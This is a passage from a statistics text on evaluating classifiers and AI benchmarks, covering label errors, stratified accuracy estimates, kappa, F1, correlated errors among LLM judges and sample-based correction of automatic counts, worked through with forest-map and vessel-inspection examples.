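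More labels of the same quality do not remove this kind of bias. Radoux and Bogaert found that 100 reference labels at 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 at 95%. A rough calculation shows why. The total error of an estimate combines its bias and its standard error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a map with many classes is 92% accurate and the reference errors are independent. With 10,000 reference labels that are 95% correct, the expected score is about 0.92 × 0.95, or 87.4%. The bias is 4.6 points and the standard error is 0.3, so the root-mean-square error is about 4.6 points. With 100 labels that are 99% correct, the bias is 0.9 points and the standard error is about 2.8, so the root-mean-square error is about 3.0 points.

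Tyukavina and colleagues conclude that it is better to put 100 times more effort into the response design than to collect 100 times more cases. That is too strong as a general rule. For a map that is 80% accurate, the same calculation gives about 4 points either way. A sample of 100 is also too small to estimate accuracy for each class.

### Faulty labels in AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks contain wrong answers too, and these errors matter more as systems improve. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked questions from 15 well-known benchmarks to make what they call platinum versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected any that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory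 or incomplete.

One question from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, states that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gave 2. Vendrow and colleagues checked 300 SVAMP questions, removed 27 and corrected three. Models averaged 18.8 apparent errors on the original questions and 4.3 on the cleaned set, so more than three-quarters of the apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark.

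Faulty labels do not necessarily explain every remaining error on an old benchmark. On Winograd WSC, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to, they accounted for only 10% of the apparent errors. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the difference between the benchmarks still shows why someone has to check the labels.

Vendrow and colleagues could not find faults in questions where every model's answer matched a wrong answer key, and they say their counts are minimums. People also make new mistakes when they relabel. Another team had already rechecked 100 mathematics questions, and the two teams differed on one, where an expert on the other team had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

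Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for faults on a larger scale, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. Item response theory is a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In the version they used, the probability that a model gives the answer in the key is

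P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. If the key is right, strong models should match it more often than weak models do. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better, which means that stronger models matched the key less often.

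They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, excluding questions with no single best answer. The rate ranged from under 1% in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K to 32% in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a test of models that judge responses.

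Land and Bikel used a language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which answer keys were wrong. It combined the judgments of several strong models, and people reviewed only some of the top cases. The 95% therefore partly reflects agreement among strong models, which the method also uses to find keys that may be wrong. If strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a correct key. Land and Bikel recommend treating the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

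They also found a likely case of shared errors. Reward models, trained to predict which responses people prefer, typically agreed with the detected wrong labels 38% of the time, but one high-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with them 78% of the time. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, the wrong labels raise its score, as wrong labels did for the weakest map in Radoux and Bogaert's simulation.

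Tests used as reference labels for computer code can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model adds features to real software and passes if its code satisfies hidden tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In another, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

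Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they rejected correct code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. A score can therefore be too low or too high. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI's engineers followed good practice by forming their own opinions before they saw the automatic analysis and by escalating disagreements. But they examined only flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. Using more reviewers doesn't guarantee that every fault is found either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three developers checked each task in that earlier benchmark, and the estimated error rate is still 5% to 10%.

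### Language models as judges

When a language model grades the outputs, its verdicts serve as the reference labels, and its errors may resemble those of the system it judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

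Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring others. The models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. To see how both can happen, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. If it gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets all of the judge's 80 right and ten more. The judge marks those ten wrong, but if the model shares the judge's wrong answer on six of the remaining ten, it scores 86 instead of 90. The measured difference between the two models is then 14 points, although the real difference is 30.

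Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

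k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

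These figures come from deliberately difficult questions. A third were the ones on which people disagreed most, so a judge could be marked wrong while agreeing with 45 people out of 100. But other studies have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the analyst ignored shared errors. The paper recommends estimating judges' accuracy and shared errors from a small set of trusted examples.

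A different kind of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another type of automatic judge. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include the judges' literal reading of the rules, unwritten conventions that human raters followed, and disagreement among the raters. A better response design might reduce at least the problem of unwritten conventions.

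An evaluator who uses a model judge should compare its verdicts with human ones on enough cases. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) used a model to decide whether AI comments on proposed code matched problems that human reviewers had raised. The judge labelled each comment confirmed, plausible or fabricated. To validate the judge, Kumar labelled 30 of the comments, ten from each category, using the same rubric and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two sets of labels agreed in 25 cases, or 83.3%.

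A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 93% for 25 out of 30. The judge would be wrong about one comment in three at the low end and about one in 14 at the high end. Kumar would have needed about 217 comments for a margin of 5 points. The 83.3% also gives the three categories equal weight, whatever their real shares. For example, the judge could be right about all the confirmed and fabricated comments but only half the plausible ones. If 70% of comments were plausible, its agreement over all comments would then be 65%.

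Kumar also had a second model judge 127 comments, and it agreed with the first on 78.7%. Comparing the two models helps find comments that are hard to classify, but it can't replace comparison with human judgments, since both models may make the same errors.

A single agreement figure is not enough, even with a large sample, because a judge can make two kinds of error, accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would give a score of 60% to a system that is right half the time, and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the score, but has to measure them again for each system, because a judge may accept more wrong answers from a system that makes the same mistakes as the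 judge.

### When there is no settled answer

Careful experts sometimes still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing it. For example, two engineers may agree on how corroded a vessel is and how likely it is to fail, but disagree on how much danger counts as serious. If the authority has a policy on that, the evaluator can write it into the response design. Otherwise, forcing the experts to agree would make the reference labels look more certain than they are.

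She can report the spread of judgments instead. Suppose five engineers judge a report, and three consider the risk serious. She gives the system 0.6 of a point for flagging the report, because that is the share of engineers who agree, or 0.4 for clearing it. The average over many reports estimates how often the system agrees with a randomly chosen engineer. She should also publish the highest possible average. If engineers split three to two on every report, no system could average more than 60%, so 58% would be close to the limit.

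Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, whereas Tyukavina and colleagues tell assessors to keep uncertain cases. Both can be right because they aim to support different claims. An evaluation of whether a model is reliable on clear questions can leave out the ambiguous ones. But the authority receives ambiguous reports every week and the system gives a verdict on all of them, so an estimate of the system's performance there has to include them.

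Later events sometimes establish the correct answer, as when an owner replants a clear-cut. For the inspection system, the evaluator could wait to see which vessels fail, but a vessel's survival would not prove that its risk was small. A flagged vessel may survive only because engineers repaired it, and most vessels that could fail in a given year do not. Outcomes are more useful when the system gives a probability, no one acts on it before the outcome is known, and there are many similar cases. The evaluator can then check whether about 10% of the vessels given a 10% chance of failure did fail.

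If experts remain divided and no outcome will settle the question, the evaluator should not publish an accuracy figure. She can still state how many engineers agreed with the system, what evidence they had and why they differed.

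## Building and reading the error matrix

The engineers have judged all 1,000 sampled reports and found a serious risk in 210 of the 300 flagged reports and 14 of the 700 cleared ones. These rates happen to match the evaluator's guesses when she planned the sample. She enters the counts in her error matrix.

| | Serious risk | No serious risk | Reports checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 210 | 90 | 300 |
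| **Cleared** | 14 | 686 | 700 |

Recall calculated directly from the left-hand column is far too high. The sample contains 224 serious risks, and the system flagged 210 of them, or 94%. But she checked one flagged report in 13 and only one cleared report in 137, so each missed risk in the sample represents about ten times as many reports as each flagged one.

### Weighting the counts

To correct for this, she multiplies the proportions in each row by that row's share of the population. Flagged reports make up 4% of the population and 70% of them show a serious risk, so correct flags make up 0.04 × 0.7, or 2.8%, of all reports. Unflagged reports make up the other 96% and 2% of them show a serious risk, so missed risks make up 0.96 × 0.02, or 1.92%, of all reports.

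| | Serious risk | No serious risk | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2.80% | 1.20% | 4% |
| **Cleared** | 1.92% | 94.08% | 96% |
| **Total** | 4.72% | 95.28% | 100% |

She can now read the results from the table:

- Overall accuracy is 2.80% + 94.08%, or 96.9%.
- Precision is 2.80 / 4, or 70%.
- Recall is 2.80 / 4.72, or 59%.

The unweighted counts would have given the right precision, because precision uses only one row. Overall accuracy would have come out at 89.6%, which is too low, and recall at 94%, which is much too high.

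The same method works for any number of classes. Let Wᵢ be the share of the population that received verdict i, nᵢ the number of those cases in the sample, and nᵢⱼ the number of them with reference label j. The estimated share of the population in each cell is

pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

Overall accuracy is the sum of the cells in which verdict and label agree. The precision of a class is its agreeing cell divided by the row total, and its recall is the same cell divided by the column total. Olofsson and colleagues give these formulas for designs whose strata are the map's classes, and recommend them for simple random samples too, because they usually make the estimates more precise.

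If the strata and the verdicts differ, the evaluator has to weight individual cases by the inverse of their inclusion probabilities. Suppose the supplier releases a new version that keeps all 300 sampled flags and also flags ten of the 700 reports that the old version cleared, two of which show a serious risk. Each old flag still represents 13.3 reports and each new one represents 137.1. The new version's precision is therefore

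(210 × 13.3 + 2 × 137.1) / (300 × 13.3 + 10 × 137.1) = 57%

whereas the unweighted counts would give 212 / 310, or 68%.

Tyukavina and colleagues ask map makers to publish the matrix as shares of the total area, so that users can calculate whatever measures they need. A user who doesn't care whether a forest is coniferous or deciduous can merge the two classes and calculate the accuracy of the combined forest class. Many studies don't report enough to allow this. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, found 40 suitable papers on classification for a statistical review, but only half reported the information needed. They excluded two studies because the published matrices did not match the published results.

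### Why the interval for recall is so wide

Each estimate needs a confidence interval. For overall accuracy, the standard error is

√(Σ Wᵢ² uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1))

where uᵢ is the share of correct verdicts in row i. For precision, it is √(u(1 − u) / (n − 1)), using only the flagged reports. Recall is harder because it combines both rows. With two classes, the formula that Olofsson and colleagues give reduces to

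SE(r) = r(1 − r) × √((SE(u) / u)² + (SE(m) / m)²)

where r is recall, u is precision and m is the share of cleared reports that show a serious risk.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 96.9% | 95.9% to 97.9% |
| Precision | 70% | 65% to 75% |
| Recall | 59% | 47% to 72% |

The two terms under the square root show that most of the uncertainty in recall comes from m, which rests on only 14 reports. The standard error of m is 26% of its value, while that of u is about 4%. If the sample had happened to contain 10 missed risks instead of 14, estimated recall would have been 67%, and with 18 it would have been 53%. Differences of that size between samples are common.

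Judging 3,000 flagged reports instead of 300 would shrink the margin on recall by only about a tenth of a point. To halve the margin, the engineers would have to judge about 2,800 cleared reports, four times as many as they did.

Map assessors face the same problem. On the hypothetical forest-change map of Olofsson and colleagues, overall accuracy is 95%, give or take 2 points, but recall for deforestation is 75%, give or take 21 points. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy would think the assessors knew the map's quality quite precisely.

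### High overall accuracy on maps and in the example

A system that cleared every report without reading it would have an overall accuracy of 95.3%, because that is the share of reports with no serious risk. The inspection system's overall accuracy is 96.9%, only 1.6 points higher. The difference is the share of all reports that it flags correctly (2.8%) minus the share that it flags wrongly (1.2%), so any system with a precision below 50% has a lower overall accuracy than one that flags nothing. An authority might be very pleased with a system that sends engineers to 10,000 sites and finds 4,000 serious risks, even though its overall accuracy would be higher if it flagged nothing.

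According to Tyukavina and colleagues, Lamarche and colleagues (2017) compared several global maps of inland water using 2,110 sites that people had labelled from very detailed images. They placed about half the sites in an error-prone stratum, mainly shorelines, lakes and river banks.

| Where the maps were compared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| All land and inland water | 98% to 100% |
| Error-prone stratum | 74% to 89% |

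The worldwide figures are high because over 95% of the area is land that every map easily classifies as land. But the error-prone stratum contains 76% of the inland water surface, so the lower figures are more relevant to anyone interested in water. Maps with similar overall figures can also differ in their class figures. CCI Water Bodies had a recall of 92% and a precision of 86% for water. Another map had a precision of 97% but missed more water, especially along lake banks, in shallows and near dams. Which is better depends on whether a user is more concerned about missing water or about mapping water where there is none.

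A recent map of tree crops, such as coffee, cocoa and oil palm, has an even larger gap between overall and class accuracy. In *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) checked their map against an independent probability sample and also tested the model on held-out examples.

| | Held-out examples | Probability sample |
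|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | not given | 99.6% |
| Precision for tree crops | 92.1% | 83% |
| Recall for tree crops | 87.0% | 66% |

Tree crops cover less than 1% of the continent, so a map that showed none would be more than 99% accurate. The real map misses about a third of them. Readers can see this because Jiang and colleagues followed the good practice guidelines and published all three figures.

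Comparing overall accuracy across studies is riskier still. Klingwort and colleagues analysed 86 results from 20 studies that used satellite or aerial data and machine learning to track progress towards the United Nations' development goals. Overall accuracy was the most commonly reported measure, and it averaged 90%. The team tested whether 14 features of the studies, such as the type of classifier and the number of classes, explained the differences in accuracy. Only the share of the largest class had a significant effect, and it accounted for 61% of the variation between studies. With only 20 studies, the analysis could easily have missed smaller effects of the other features. Even so, ranking these classifiers by overall accuracy would largely mean ranking them by the share of their data that belonged to the largest class.

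### How precision changes with prevalence

A balanced test set would give the inspection system the same recall as the authority's own reports but a precision of 98% instead of 70%, because it has few safe reports to cause false alarms. The effect of prevalence on precision is easiest to see in odds. If 70% of flags are correct, the odds that a flag is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33. In general,

odds that a flag is correct = odds of a serious risk in the population × (r / f)

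where f is the share of safe reports that the system flags. The ratio r / f, known as the positive likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the system flags a risky report than a safe one. For the inspection system it is 59.3% / 1.26%, or about 47. Before anyone reads a report, the odds that it shows a serious risk are 4.72 to 95.28, or 0.0495. A flag multiplies them by 47 and brings them to 2.33.

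The table shows what would happen if the same system, with the same recall and the same f, worked through reports from safer industries.

| Prevalence of serious risk | Precision | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of clearing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.72% | 70% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| 1% | 32% | 98.3% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

As serious risks become rarer, overall accuracy rises, but a larger share of the flags are false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, engineers would make about 21 wasted visits for every useful one. A buyer with risks that rare would find a far smaller share of flags correct than the 98% in a balanced test.

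Prevalence can vary widely even within one field. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites studies of Crohn's disease in which it ranged from 20% to 70% between groups of patients. A test that was right about 80% of people with the disease and 80% of those without it would have a precision of 50% where prevalence was 20% and about 90% where it was 70%. Foody adds that recall is independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are perfect, since errors in the labels can badly distort recall when a class is rare.

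*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference an enriched test set can make. Mughees and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise cultivated land in Maine, where it covers only about 3% of the state. To give the classifiers enough examples, they kept only image patches in which at least 10% of pixels were cultivated, which raised the cultivated share to about 22%. On held-out patches, one classifier had an overall accuracy of 93.7% and a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right in each class) of 90.8%.

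If 22% of the test pixels were cultivated, those two figures imply a recall of about 86%, a false alarm rate of about 4%, and a precision of about 86% on the test patches. At a prevalence of 3%, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 40%. The map's overall accuracy would be about 96%, lower than the 97% for a map that showed no farmland at all. These figures are rough and may be too harsh, since much of Maine is unbroken forest, which may be easier to classify than the edges of fields. Mughees and colleagues say that their test results are not estimates for the state.

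Prevalence can't explain every difference between a test set and real use. In the tree-crop study, recall fell from 87% on the held-out examples to 66% on the probability sample, but a change in prevalence alone would not have changed recall. Presumably the held-out examples were easier, or the reference labels differed in quality. Adjusting only for prevalence would therefore have left the map's makers too optimistic.

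### The case for and against kappa

Cohen's kappa is an older attempt to stop a common class from inflating the score. It asks how much better the agreement is than one would expect by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is overall accuracy. C is the agreement one would expect if the system handed out its flags at random, in the same numbers. The inspection system flags 4% of reports and 4.72% are serious, so

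C = 0.04 × 0.0472 + 0.96 × 0.9528 = 0.917

and kappa is (0.969 − 0.917) / (1 − 0.917), or about 0.63. A system that cleared everything would have a kappa of zero despite its 95.3% accuracy. This is the best argument for kappa, and Tyukavina and colleagues acknowledge that people proposed it for map assessment partly for this reason.

They nevertheless strongly discourage using kappa, citing Pontius and Millones (2011) and Foody (2020), as the 2006 and 2014 guidelines also did. Olofsson and colleagues give three reasons. First, kappa does not describe anything a user would experience, because a randomly chosen verdict is right 97% of the time, not 63%. Second, the correction for chance assumes that the system assigns classes at random in the proportions found on the map, but those proportions result from classification and are not random. Third, kappa usually rises and falls with overall accuracy,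 so it adds little.

The last objection often holds for two maps of the same place. Mughees and colleagues, who still report kappa, compared their map and an official crop map with human judgments at 385 points. Their map agreed with the judgments at 95.3% of points and had a kappa of 0.82, while the official map agreed at 91.7% and had a kappa of 0.72. Both measures rank the maps in the same order. But when the inspection system is compared with one that clears everything, kappa shows the difference much more clearly than overall accuracy does.

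A more serious problem is that kappa still depends on prevalence. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the inspection system would have a kappa of 0.41 at a prevalence of 1%, and 0.08 at 0.1%. A reader therefore can't compare the system's kappa of 0.63 with one from another population, or look it up on a scale of "good" and "poor" agreement. Kappa also makes no distinction between false alarms and missed risks. The authority can identify the system that clears everything just as easily from its recall, which is zero, and can see from precision and recall what kind of mistake to expect.

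The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a newer candidate for a single score, uses all four cells of the matrix. For the inspection system, it is also about 0.63. Foody shows that a system can do poorly and still score highly if the reference labels share its errors, contrary to the argument of MCC's advocates that a high score requires doing well on both classes. Suppose half of all cases are positive and each is classified by a coin toss, so the true MCC is zero. If 30% of the reference labels are wrong, all on cases the coin also gets wrong, the apparent MCC is 0.6.

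### F1 and the cost of each error

Writing the F1 score in terms of the matrix makes its assumption about costs visible:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed risks)

A false alarm and a missed risk lower F1 by the same amount. Tyukavina and colleagues note that the two errors may not matter equally to a user, and say that F1 should always be reported with precision and recall. F1 ignores correct clearances, so a large safe class doesn't inflate it, but it still changes with prevalence because precision does.

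The inspection system has an F1 of 0.64. Suppose the authority could also choose a stricter setting, which flags only the clearest cases, or a more cautious one, which also flags cases with weaker evidence.

| | Strict | Current | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 2,640 | 4,000 | 6,900 |
| False alarms | 280 | 1,200 | 3,130 |
| Missed risks | 2,360 | 1,920 | 950 |
| Precision | 89% | 70% | 55% |
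| Recall | 50% | 59% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Kappa and F1 can barely tell the settings apart, and overall accuracy favours the strict one. Yet the strict setting misses about two and a half times as many serious risks as the cautious one. To choose between them, the authority has to say how bad each error is. With one wasted visit as the unit of cost, and k as the cost of a missed risk,

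total cost = false alarms + k × missed risks

| Cost of a missed risk, in wasted visits | Strict | Current | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,640 | 3,120 | 4,080 |
| 20 | 47,480 | 39,600 | 22,130 |

The strict setting is best if the two errors are equally bad. The cautious setting is best once a missed risk is slightly more than twice as bad as a wasted visit. Since a missed risk could kill someone, the authority may not need an exact value of k to decide. It only has to agree that k is well above two and that its engineers have time for 6,900 visits.

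With more than two classes, the evaluator can assign a penalty to every cell of the matrix, multiply it by the cell's share and add the results. Some map assessors have done this for particular uses, such as climate modeling, where confusion between classes with similar physical properties gets a smaller penalty because it changes the model's results less. The people who bear the consequences of the errors should set the penalties before they see the scores.

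Users of the same map can reasonably have opposite priorities. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest that officials who send law enforcement to stop illegal clearing need high precision, even if the map misses some deforestation, because they don't have the resources for many trips to intact forest. Someone using a map to define sampling strata may prefer high recall, since a missed patch in a huge stratum does more harm than a false alarm.

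Map errors can also harm people who didn't choose the map. The European Union's rules on deforestation-free products bar imports of certain commodities from land that was forest at the end of 2020. Jiang and colleagues found that an official map of 2020 forest cover, which people often consult for this purpose, labelled as forest 3.27 million hectares that their own map showed as tree crops. Many of the remaining disagreements were in places with small coffee farms, where shade trees make a plot look like woodland. If a farmer there replants old bushes, the map could make it look as if she had cleared a forest. The rules don't allow officials to rely on such a map alone, but she could still lose a buyer because of a false alert.

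### Language models that guess

The kind of error also matters when a language model answers questions, because a confident wrong answer is usually worse than no answer. An engineer who asks for a vessel's pressure limit and gets no answer will look in the manual, but if she gets a wrong answer, she may act on it.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this separately. It is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined. It shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which does not penalise refusals.

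In autumn 2026, the leading models differed greatly in how often they guessed, and these differences were hard to predict from their overall rankings. The table lists the rates alongside scores on the company's Intelligence Index, which covers coding, science, office work and knowledge.

| Model | Guessing rate | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 60 |
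| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 51% | 57 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported GPT-6 Astra's rate in September, before revising the questions, so the rate is not strictly comparable with the other two. It was still a large improvement on the 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company introduced the current index in late October, Gemini 4 Argon guessed least of all the models tested but came sixth overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

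Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the guessing rate a weight of 5% in its index, so a 40-point difference in that rate changes the index by only about 2 points. That may be sensible for a general ranking, since many tasks don't involve recalling facts. Someone who wants a model for looking up pressure limits would choose a very different weight.

The guessing rate is also incomplete by itself, because it leaves out how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a guessing rate of 100%, but it gives fewer wrong answers than a model with a guessing rate of 20% that answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly. The published scores for two of the leading models imply that, out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 correctly and about 22 wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. About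 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were therefore right, compared with about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

Claude Fable 5.1 therefore ranks higher on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score by 54 to 46. The net score gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one. With these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right one did good. That might be true of a pub quiz but is unlikely to be true of pressure vessel design. The scoring rule also changed the winner when the company launched the test in November 2025. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), xAI's Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first once wrong answers counted against a model.

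## Correcting automatic scores with a smaller expert sample

The safety authority may also want to know how many of last year's reports show a serious risk, perhaps to set a repair budget. The quickest way is to count the system's flags, which gives 4,000, or 4.0% of all reports. The estimate from the engineers' sample is about 4,700. An evaluator can combine the system's verdicts on every report with the engineers' conclusions on a few. The same method corrects the score that an automatic grader gives an AI system.

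### Counting verdicts and counting pixels

The number of flags differs from the number of serious risks because of the system's two kinds of error:

flags = serious risks + false alarms − missed risks

By the evaluator's estimates, the system's count of 4,000 equals the 4,720 actual risks plus 1,200 false alarms minus 1,920 missed risks. The count would be right only if false alarms and missed risks were equally common. Running the system on more reports would not correct this imbalance. On a million similar reports, the count would be too low by about 7,200.

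Map makers call the same shortcut pixel counting. Counting the pixels labelled "forest" gives a biased estimate of forest area because every map has errors, though Tyukavina and colleagues concede that the method seems intuitive. The bias can have financial consequences. As Olofsson and colleagues explain, one way to estimate a country's carbon emissions from forests is to multiply the area of each kind of forest change by an emissions factor, so an error in the area produces the same percentage error in the emissions estimate.

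Readers can calculate the bias from published accuracy figures, because the ratio of flags to serious risks equals recall divided by precision. For the inspection system, that ratio is 59.3% / 70%, or 0.85. A water map with a recall of 92% and a precision of 86% would show about 7% too much water.

The count also changes with the system's threshold, even though the reports stay the same. The table repeats the three settings the authority could choose from, each applied to the same 4,720 serious risks.

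| Setting | Overall accuracy | Flags | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 97.4% | 2,640 | 44% too low |
| Current | 96.9% | 4,000 | 15% too low |
| Cautious | 95.9% | 6,900 | 46% too high |

The current setting gives the best total but not the best overall accuracy. If the authority switched from the strict setting to the cautious one, its flag count would more than double, and someone might conclude that sites had become more dangerous.

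Some map makers choose the threshold so that the pixel count matches an estimate from a reference sample. Tyukavina and colleagues' examples include maps of soybean fields in South America and of forest lost to fire worldwide. Such a map still has errors, but they cancel out over the area the makers chose for the match. They may not cancel out within a single province. Similarly, a threshold that produced 4,720 flags nationally could produce far too many flags for chemical plants and too few for warehouses.

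### Adding the average error back

To correct the count, the evaluator writes each verdict and each engineer's conclusion as a number, 1 for a serious risk and 0 for none. Her estimate is

corrected share = mean verdict over all cases + weighted mean of (expert − verdict) in the sample

The difference is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed risk and 0 when the engineers agree with the system. Among the 300 flagged reports she checked, the differences average −90/300, or −0.3. Among the 700 cleared ones, they average 14/700, or 0.02. Weighting each pile by its share of all reports gives

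0.04 + 0.04 × (−0.3) + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0472

or 4.7%. Without the weights, the average difference would be (14 − 90)/1,000, or −7.6 points, which would bring the estimate to an impossible −3.6%.

The standard error is

√(Σ Wᵢ² mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1))

where Wᵢ is a pile's share of all reports, mᵢ is the share of its sampled reports that show a serious risk, and nᵢ is the number checked. It comes to 0.52 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 5.7%, or from 3,700 to 5,700 reports. As with recall, nearly all the uncertainty (about 96% of the variance) comes from the cleared pile.

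The interval includes 4.0%, so the sample does not prove that the flag count is too low. However, the count alone cannot show how wrong it might be. Treating the 100,000 verdicts as 100,000 measurements would give a margin of only 0.12 points around 4.0%, and adding more reports would shrink that margin without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

The formula starts from the system's verdicts, but they cancel out. Every report in the flagged pile has a verdict of 1, so adding the average difference replaces that 1 with 0.70, the share that engineers found serious. In the cleared pile, 0 becomes 0.02. The estimate is therefore 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.02, which uses the verdicts only to sort reports into piles. For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues prefer to call such a figure a "sample-based" estimate. Some people who certify forest-monitoring programmes took the older names, "bias-adjusted"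 and "error-adjusted", to mean that the map's own values were part of the result.

Sorting the reports by the system's verdicts still saves about 670 expert judgments. If the evaluator had no system and drew 1,000 reports at random, her margin would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.0, and engineers would have to judge about 1,670 reports to bring it down to 1.0.

The correction changes the total but not the individual verdicts. Jiang and colleagues note that their map of South American tree crops has the same pixel labels after the adjustment as before. Likewise, the authority learns that its files probably contain about 1,900 serious risks, but not which reports they are in.

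### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians working on machine learning developed nearly the same estimator in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It combines a model's predictions for many cases with true labels for a small random sample. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, point out that its formula for an average is identical to one that map specialists had already studied. For a simple random sample, that formula is the one above with equal weights. Lu and colleagues also show that when the map is large, prediction-powered inference gives nearly the same confidence intervals for the area of a class as the estimators in the map guidelines.

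The newer method is more general in two ways. The predictions can be scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and the quantity of interest can be a relationship, such as how forest cover changes with elevation. A later version also has a tuning factor, λ:

estimate = expert mean in the sample + λ × (mean verdict over all cases − mean verdict in the sample)

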